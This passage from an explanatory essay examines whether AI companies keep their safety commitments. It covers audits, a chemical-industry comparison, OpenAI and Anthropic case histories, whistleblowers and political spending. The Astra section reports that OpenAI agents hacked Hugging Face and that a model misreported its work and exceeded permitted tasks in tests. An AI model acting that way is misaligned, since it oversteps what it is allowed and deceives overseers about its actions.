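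Stelling and colleagues scored commitments that used "may" lower than those that used "will", and two companies made their wording less definite while the study was under way. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. In the next version, it removed the example and the dates and referred to "historical rates". Outsiders could try to measure a doubling, but without that example they have to judge whether progress has accelerated "substantially", which is open to dispute.

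Stelling and colleagues have a conflict of interest. They did the study at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were lenient towards G42.

Their scores also cover only what companies wrote down, so a company that made strong promises and ignored them would score higher than one with good practices and a short document. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there are still no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks.

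### Where the audits agree

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

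Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in all three audits, and xAI is well behind them in the two that include it. The audits disagree mainly about Google DeepMind and Meta. Meta scores one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind in the audit of frameworks but lower in the other two. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework has more explicit promises, while broader audits also give credit for things like safety research.

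The three audits agree about the leaders, but this is weaker evidence than three matching results would normally be, because all three rely heavily on documents that companies choose to publish. A company that writes a lot about safety will tend to do well in each. Scores also depend a lot on the standard used. Anthropic satisfied 80% of the White House indicators, where some published evidence was enough for a point, but got only 34% when Stelling and colleagues compared its framework with practice in older industries.

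### What happened in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry made similar promises decades earlier, and researchers could check them against pollution measurements. Its trade association started the Responsible Care program in 1989. A few years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the American public had lost confidence in the whole industry.

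King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the programme, which required every member of the association to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste but not by any set amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year and did not need outside verification. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

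King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, using the reports of toxic emissions that companies had to file with the government. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size making similar products.

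Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members also reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they are cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up improvement.

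Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half during those years. An audit that covered only Responsible Care's members could easily have credited the program with part of this fall. The audits of AI companies' promises have the same weakness.

Later research found mixed results. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxic pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same economists, found that membership reduced accidents. The estimated reduction was about three accidents a year per 100 plants using one method and 0.66 using another. Perhaps companies took the safety codes more seriously because an explosion damages their own plants, while much of the harm from pollution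 falls on other people.

In 2005 the association began requiring outside certification. If a lack of outside checking had been the main problem, members should have improved. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no clear effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. King was more hopeful in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing evidence that members had become more likely to use management systems that reduce toxic waste. These results may be compatible, since a plant can adopt a better system without cutting its emissions enough for researchers to detect.

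### Which promises do companies keep?

Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises. Precision clearly helps auditors, but it is less clear whether it also improves compliance. Two of the White House indicators come from the same vague sentence, in which companies agreed to advance AI safety research and to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse. Twelve of the 16 companies satisfied the research indicator, but only two satisfied the one on teams. The difference may reflect how Wang and colleagues interpreted each phrase as much as what the companies did.

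A deadline makes a late company easy to identify. The Seoul deadline may have encouraged some companies to publish, but most of the original signatories had not met every part of the promise by then. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The timing suggests that the laws had an effect, but they also specified what companies had to publish, so the deadlines may not have been the main reason.

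The chemical studies give little support to the idea that outside checks are enough on their own. This may be because certifiers can confirm that a plant follows the right procedures without finding out whether those procedures reduce pollution. An audit of an AI company's framework could have the same flaw. Anthropic's framework in 2025 provided for outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

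The best case for penalties is the nuclear inspection scheme described earlier. King and Lenox report that its inspectors twice gave their assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can see what a company is doing and have no stake in protecting it. But there were also fewer nuclear companies, and they competed less with one another, so penalties may not be the only reason the scheme worked.

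The evidence most strongly supports the conclusion that a promise may change very little without outside checks or penalties. That evidence covers thousands of plants but only one industry, and the effect on accidents is an important exception. No audit of AI companies has isolated the effect of precise promises, deadlines, checks or penalties.

California's SB 53 now requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, with fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine is also small compared with what a delay might cost. In the earlier example, a company faced a 2 billion dollar delay and a 20% chance of detection, so its expected fine for one violation would be at most 200,000 dollars. The fine alone would not make it worthwhile for that company to wait, though the law may still have some effect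 by making a broken promise public and official.

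## Histories of companies whose promises met commercial pressure

An audit scores a company's promises at one moment. Outsiders who follow a single promise over several years can also learn what the company would have had to give up to keep it, what the company did when that sacrifice grew, and what reason it gave. If the documents are good enough, such a history can show that commercial pressure changed a decision at least once, but not how often that happens.

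The choice of cases can also mislead. Suppose companies make 100 safety commitments and keep 80. Journalists report 15 of the 20 broken commitments but only 5 of the 80 kept ones, because broken promises are more newsworthy. Three-quarters of the reported commitments were then broken, compared with one-fifth of all commitments. Companies distort the record in the other direction when they announce their restraint but not their shortcuts. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best-documented histories partly because they promised more than most of their rivals and so had more promises to break.

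### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Compute, or computing power, is among an AI company's scarcest resources. Chips that run safety experiments can't train the next product or process paying customers' requests at the same time.

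Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this share. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year into a planned four-year project.

OpenAI denies that it broke the promise. In a letter to US senators that summer, it wrote that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company and that OpenAI was still keeping it. The announcement gives some support to both sides. OpenAI mentioned the 20% in the same sentence as the new team, but also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute.

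The amount is also unclear. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The pledge would then be for 20 units, or an average of 5 a year over four years. If the company used 100 units a year, safety research would get 5% of them. If its use grew to 400 units a year, the same 5 units would be 1.25%. A *New Yorker* investigation put the team's actual share at 1–2%, according to the summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. That is far below 20%, but nobody can calculate the shortfall without knowing what OpenAI counted and over what period.

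Competition for chips probably wasn't the only reason the team ended. Sutskever had sat on the board that dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and he was rarely seen after Altman returned. Any organisation might take resources away from a team whose leader had just tried to remove its chief executive.

### The price of criticising a former employer

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign even though he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

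The threat of forfeiting shares deters criticism much more than simply owning them does. If a former employee holds shares worth 2 million dollars and their criticism might lower the company's value by 0.1%, speaking out would cost them 2,000 dollars through the share price, while forfeiture would cost them the full 2 million.

Journalists published the terms in May 2024. Altman apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known of the provision, although his signature was on company documents that contained it. Soon after the terms became public, when keeping them had become more embarrassing than useful, OpenAI removed them and released most former staff from their agreements. The company had not publicly promised that employees could speak freely, so the terms didn't break a safety commitment, but they made broken commitments harder to detect.

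### What happened to non-profit control

OpenAI's founders tried to protect its mission through its legal structure. They set it up as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 they added a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their original stake. Any profit above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the subsidiary.

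OpenAI's board used its power once, when it dismissed Altman, and he was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Many of them were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Money may not explain their threat, since the board gave almost no reasons for its decision and many employees trusted Altman. Whatever their motives, the employees could take the business elsewhere, so the board's legal control was of little use.

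In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the non-profit's control, saying that it needed far more capital and that investors wanted ordinary shares. Former employees objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, had the power to challenge the proposal. OpenAI gave up part of the plan. The restructuring completed in October 2025 removed the cap on returns and made the business a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the shares and appoints the board. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

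Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued over the change. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #169* that the case failed in May 2026 because Musk had waited too long to sue, so it did not settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Two state officials, who had legal powers and held no shares, defended those promises most effectively.

### The clause about rivals and the shelved model

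OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards those abilities require. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

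A reasonable argument for the clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack. The clause also reduces the disadvantage of being the only careful company, which makes it easier to start out careful. Its weakness is that the least careful company can set the standard for the others, and OpenAI itself judges whether a rival has done so.

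OpenAI acted more cautiously in the summer of 2026 than the clause might suggest. In August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also stopped some training for two weeks after its agents hacked Hugging Face. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Its closest rival, Anthropic, did not delay and insisted in the same weeks that its own precautions were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

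On 28 September OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it misreported what it had done or went beyond its permitted tasks (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer withholding a model on safety grounds.

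OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it went without an improved version for a month or two and probably kept its place in the market. Caution also had commercial advantages. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that companies' calls for caution could appeal to investors.

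The decision is still good evidence that an alignment test can stop a launch at a frontier AI company without a regulator ordering it. It doesn't show whether a test could stop the launch of a model that OpenAI needed to catch up with a rival.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, but they also believed that they had to build advanced models to study the dangers. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* called this a paradox. At first the company tried to avoid leading the race, and in March 2023 it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had finished a first version of its Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research until other companies' public models had narrowed the gap. The delay was expensive, because ChatGPT came out that November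 and came to dominate the market.

Later in 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined a series of AI Safety Levels with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company committed to stop building more powerful models or delay their release if its ability to build models outpaced its ability to protect them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy, and stressed that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

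Anthropic's promise changed what the company did while the cost was moderate. In May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a post on the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy had pushed it to develop these filters and that the cost had been reasonable.

Over the same period, it loosened several requirements:

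| Date | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allowed six months instead of three between full rounds of tests | The shorter limit led to rushed testing |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests by the time it built models at the current level | Dangerous abilities don't come grouped in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders | Theft by the few employees capable of it hardly affected the risks at that level |
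| February 2026 | Removed the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did | One company can't keep the total risk low by itself |

Anthropic relaxed all four requirements shortly before or after they would have caused inconvenience. The first change came after Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, and the third came in the month when level 3 first applied. The reason for each change is plausible on its own, and a policy written in 2023 was bound to need correction. Other revisions made the policy stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help states develop weapons.

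The largest change came in February 2026, and Anthropic gave three reasons for it. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulation. Third, the highest levels of protection might be impossible for any company to achieve alone, since the strongest security standard would probably need help from national security agencies.

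These reasons rest on an argument about competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if it paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. In earlier versions, Anthropic had also warned that it might lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without similar ones, so the original promise was less absolute than many readers thought.

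Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, though this promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly, taking more care when rivals are far behind than when they are near. The second situation is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor near that level can make a strong case for safety, in which case it will match their precautions. The company says it also remains free to pause at any other time, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

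Observers with no stake in the company disagreed about whether the change was bad. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argued that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, and gave it credit for doing so openly.

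The history fits the earlier account of promises that stop being credible when they become harder to keep. Anthropic kept its promise while it could withstand the commercial harm and rewrote it before that harm could become ruinous. Anthropic may also be right that a lone pause would do more harm than good if the remaining companies were careless. But any company in a race would find this argument convenient whether or not it was true, so outsiders can learn very little from Anthropic making it. They could learn more from its willingness to accept binding rules that apply to every company, because such rules would not put it behind its rivals.

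### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges "quietly", and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

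More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include the physicist Max Tegmark, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, campaigners for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. People with such different aims are unlikely to share one bias, though they may also have signed for different reasons.

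Public documents support part of the case against Anthropic. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and that Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In June, Anthropic had urged AI developers to consider slowing down or pausing because of the risks of self-improving AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026). Anthropic had also weakened its pledges. It announced the February change and explained it at length, so it is unfair to say that it made that change "quietly". The word fits the smaller revisions better, although they also appear in a public list.

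The conclusion is harder to support. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the statement criticises the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. It also doesn't compare Anthropic with its rivals, although it acknowledges that they are racing too. Anthropic came first or second in each of the three audits that scored companies on their promises, but even the most careful company in an industry can be too careless for the public's good.

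Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety depends partly on public attention, and the eve of a record IPO was a good time to get it. These interests are a reason to check the charges, and anyone can check most of them by reading Anthropic's policies.

A few weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had answered a similar critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or influence. Mowshowitz sets out both men's lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's includes delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Calvin's includes the removal of the pause commitment, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and the remark "you can't do safety from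 second place". Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions involved sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

### The dispute over military uses

The best evidence on Amodei's side is a dispute with the US government that peaked in the same week as the February policy change. The Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. By refusing, it risked a contract worth up to 200 million dollars and the goodwill of the US government.

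The government carried out its threats by telling federal agencies to stop using Claude and labelling Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, which discouraged defence contractors from using its products. Anthropic kept the restrictions and went to court. The case was still unresolved in November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

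This refusal counts as a costly signal, though it has other possible explanations. Many of Anthropic's employees and customers approved, and the company might have lost some of them if it had given in. The case is also about how customers may use a model, which is separate from whether the company builds models too dangerous to control.

Two differences may explain why Anthropic kept one promise and dropped the other. The two restrictions were simple enough that everyone would have noticed a retreat, whereas people could argue for years about whether a model had crossed a threshold that required a pause. Losing government business also did heavy but limited damage, while a long pause as rivals continued might have ended Anthropic's position as a leading company. Two decisions by one company can't show which difference mattered more.

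### Who controls Anthropic after the flotation

Anthropic raised more than 81 billion dollars in its flotation. Its filing for the sale set out a structure that gives shareholders almost no influence, which is unusual when they pay that much.

Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through their own holding company, hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their ordinary shares, but doing so would not reduce this control. It ends only when the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

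This protects Anthropic's managers from shareholders who might want to replace them for delaying a profitable model, but it doesn't protect safety decisions from the managers. Under the February policy, the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, then inform the board and the trust. They need approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals already impose similar risks. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, which has no veto.

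The founders also still hold valuable stakes in Anthropic. Suppose a delay would reduce the value of one founder's stake by 1 billion dollars. If the founder gives away 80%, the personal loss falls to 200 million dollars, which is still a considerable reason to avoid the delay. Whatever its voting rules, the company also needs customers, computing power and staff, some of whom take part of their pay in shares.

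The trust is the only part of this structure designed to have no stake in the share price. Since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, which gives it better information. Its main power is still to choose directors, and OpenAI's board found in 2023 that such a power may achieve little if employees and investors side with the chief executive. The trust's role has no end date but can be amended.

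### Google's late safety report

Google also failed to keep a much smaller promise. In 2023 it agreed, as part of the White House commitments, to publish safety information whenever it released a significant new model. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the usual report, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google published a six-page report in mid-April and fuller details later.

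Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it publishes reports when a model becomes generally available. It also said it had tested the model's safety beforehand. If so, Google would only have had to write up the results sooner or launch a few weeks later to keep its promise. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments.

No one has shown that the delay harmed anybody. The case is useful because so little was at stake. Anthropic could argue that pausing alone would be dangerous for the world, but nobody could say that about publishing a report on time. Pressure from the launch schedule more likely explains the delay, along with a definition of "release" that gave the company some discretion over when the promise applied.

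### Employees as a check

Much of what the public knows about these cases came from employees. Employees can warn the public or report a breach to the authorities. They can also threaten to leave, and AI companies find good researchers hard to replace.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly warning that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety (Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development*, 2026). Public interest in AI risk then surged, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). It isn't clear that the resignation caused these calls. According to the Los Angeles Times report, the companies treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to promote their own safety work.

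Fortune reported in August 2024 that at least eight researchers besides Sutskever and Leike had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman. Each departure may have warned the public, but it also left fewer people inside the company to object next time.

Staff can act together without resigning. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Amodei and the chief scientist of OpenAI also signed, so employees were not defying their leadership by signing, at least at Anthropic. The signatories also asked for coordination among all companies, which would set each of them back less than pausing alone. Even so, 267 people signed anonymously. Some may dislike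 publicity, but others may have feared consequences for their careers.

Share ownership can weaken employees as a check on a company, since a delay may cost them money. The effect is likely to be greatest when a whole workforce acts together, as it did at OpenAI in 2023, because a mass departure can destroy a company's value and a single critic can't. Listing the company on a stock market may reduce the effect, because once staff are free to sell their shares, they can do so and then speak out or leave with less to lose.

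Companies have made some promises to employees who raise concerns. Under its policy, Anthropic allows anonymous reports of breaches, promises protection from retaliation, and rules out agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises are easier to check than a promise about risk, since a former employee can publish an agreement that breaks them. But the company investigates the reports itself, and its board hears of a report only through managers unless it is serious or concerns the officer in charge of the policy.

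A company can't revise the protection that the law gives whistleblowers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and prohibits them from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a hidden test result may have to rely on weaker general laws. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, so a safety researcher who goes straight to the press or posts a warning online, as Coxon did, can't count on it.

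## Records of political spending and comments to regulators

Companies and campaign groups also try to influence the laws that would apply to the whole AI industry. In the United States, many political groups must report who gives them money, and federal agencies publish most of the comments they receive on proposed rules. Outsiders can therefore compare what people say about regulation with what they fund and the evidence they send to officials. The records don't show what anyone asked for in private meetings.

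### Two networks in the 2026 elections

Two rival networks of political groups spent heavily on the November 2026 US elections. Leading the Future wants a single national approach to AI regulation and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Public First Action and its affiliates want stricter oversight and oppose pre-emption, in which a federal law stops states from making their own AI rules.

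The largest known donors on both sides have a financial stake in AI. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders gave the group $50 million. Anthropic pledged $20 million to Public First Action in February and had given at least $40 million by October.

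The fundraising totals below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action and affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
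| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Backed candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Each network describes itself as serving the public. In the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said the group wants a "smart" national framework that creates jobs and helps the country compete with China. A spokesperson for Public First Action said it was amplifying the public's call for safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation were trying to buy. Leading the Future's advertisements discuss subjects such as immigration and the economy, and some don't mention AI, so voters who see those can't tell that AI policy is the reason the group paid for them.

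Brockman's public statements are hard to reconcile with his donations. In the autumn he signed a voluntary agreement with the White House in which OpenAI promised to work with independent auditors. At the end of November he and Sam Altman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Yet Leading the Future, a group he funded, had supported candidates who oppose "heavy-handed" regulation. OpenAI said that the donation was personal, and Brockman has written that being in favour of AI doesn't mean being against regulation. His positions could be consistent if he wants one strict national law for the most powerful models and few other rules, but the group did not campaign for a strict law. He withdrew from a plan to give it another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

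### Who must name their donors

Disclosure rules depend on the type of organisation. A super PAC, a kind of political action committee, can spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertisements but must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(4) non-profit, named after a section of the tax code, can campaign on issues without naming its donors. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the non-profit but not the non-profit's own donors.

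Both networks include a group of this kind. Leading the Future funds Build American AI, which runs advertisements about policy. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) group and funds three super PACs. *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, a Transformer article from earlier in the campaign, calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to its super PACs came from undisclosed donors. That money couldn't have come from Anthropic's first $20 million, which Anthropic gave on condition that it not be used to influence federal elections. The condition has a limited effect, because Anthropic's money can pay for polling and events, leaving other donations free for elections.

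Some people gave to the super PACs directly, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Cohen gave $500,000 and said he wanted to counteract the industry's political spending.

Leading the Future named all its donors, but their names may not show a company's role. OpenAI can say it stayed out of the elections, even though its president was among the biggest spenders. The AI search company Perplexity is a government contractor, so the law bars it from spending on elections, but a legally separate company called Perplex AI gave Leading the Future $100,000.

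### What the money achieved

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but this is weak evidence about the effect of its money, because many of them were running in safe seats and would probably have won anyway. Several also had little record on AI.

The best-known contest between the networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Both networks then largely withdrew from the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites the Intercept's finding that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Public opinion may have been one reason, since by election day two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

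Winning candidates don't always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it spent the most to help, called for federal "guardrails" on AI.

A network needs less influence to stop a bill than to pass one. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. The threat of spending may also discourage a politician from proposing a bill, and no filing would record that decision.

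These networks receive only part of their donors' political giving. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's total for the election cycle at $116 million, mainly for Republicans. Much of that money may have been unrelated to AI.

### Evidence in comments to federal agencies

Before a US agency makes a rule, it usually publishes a proposal, invites anyone to comment and must consider the comments. Agencies also ask for information before deciding whether to propose a rule. A company could use these consultations to overwhelm officials who have far less technical knowledge than it does. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls this information capture, in which the regulated industry gains control through the volume and complexity of what it submits.

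Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 federal consultations on AI. From 13,698 comments, they removed those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with copies from mass campaigns and unusable files, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. In a check against documents they had labelled by hand, about a fifth of the items the model found were wrong, and it missed between a tenth and a fifth of the real ones.

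Longer comments cite more sources, so Tran and colleagues estimated how many each kind of commenter would cite at the same length:

| Commenter | Sources in a comment of typical length | Compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 times |
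| Business | 4.0 | – |
| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times |

Businesses relied mainly on websites. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did at equal length.

Tran and colleagues also counted how often organisations cited their own work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once. Thirty-eight of them made 55% of all self-citations, and this group included universities, businesses, trade associations and civil society organisations. Differences between types of commenter were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

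One result looks worse for businesses. When they cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints. Tran and colleagues describe this finding as exploratory, and it rests on only 117 citations. It also needs to be set beside how often each group cited itself:

| Commenter | Research works cited | Its own works | Its own preprints | Own preprints per 100 works cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
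| Business | 748 | 117 | 75 | 10 |
| Civil society organisation | 1,302 | 179 | 87 | 7 |
| University | 1,146 | 462 | 178 | 16 |

Universities therefore cited their own preprints more, as a share of all the research they cited, than businesses did. Preprints made up 42% of all citations to research. Of the distinct preprints that commenters cited, 43.5% later appeared in peer-reviewed publications.

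These results count against information capture through public comments, in which companies would overwhelm officials with studies. Companies cited less research than other groups, even in total, although businesses filed more comments than any other type of organisation. But companies may leave the formal argument to trade associations, which often speak for businesses and cited legal sources at 3.3 times the businesses' rate and government documents at 2.3 times. A comment can also contain a lot of technical detail without citing anything.

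Tran and colleagues describe civil society organisations as "honest brokers", meaning experts who give officials a wider range of options. But the researchers did not examine which side each cited source supported, and a campaign group can cite 50 sources that all support one option. They also write that these groups seem to draw on whatever supports their position, which is closer to ordinary advocacy.

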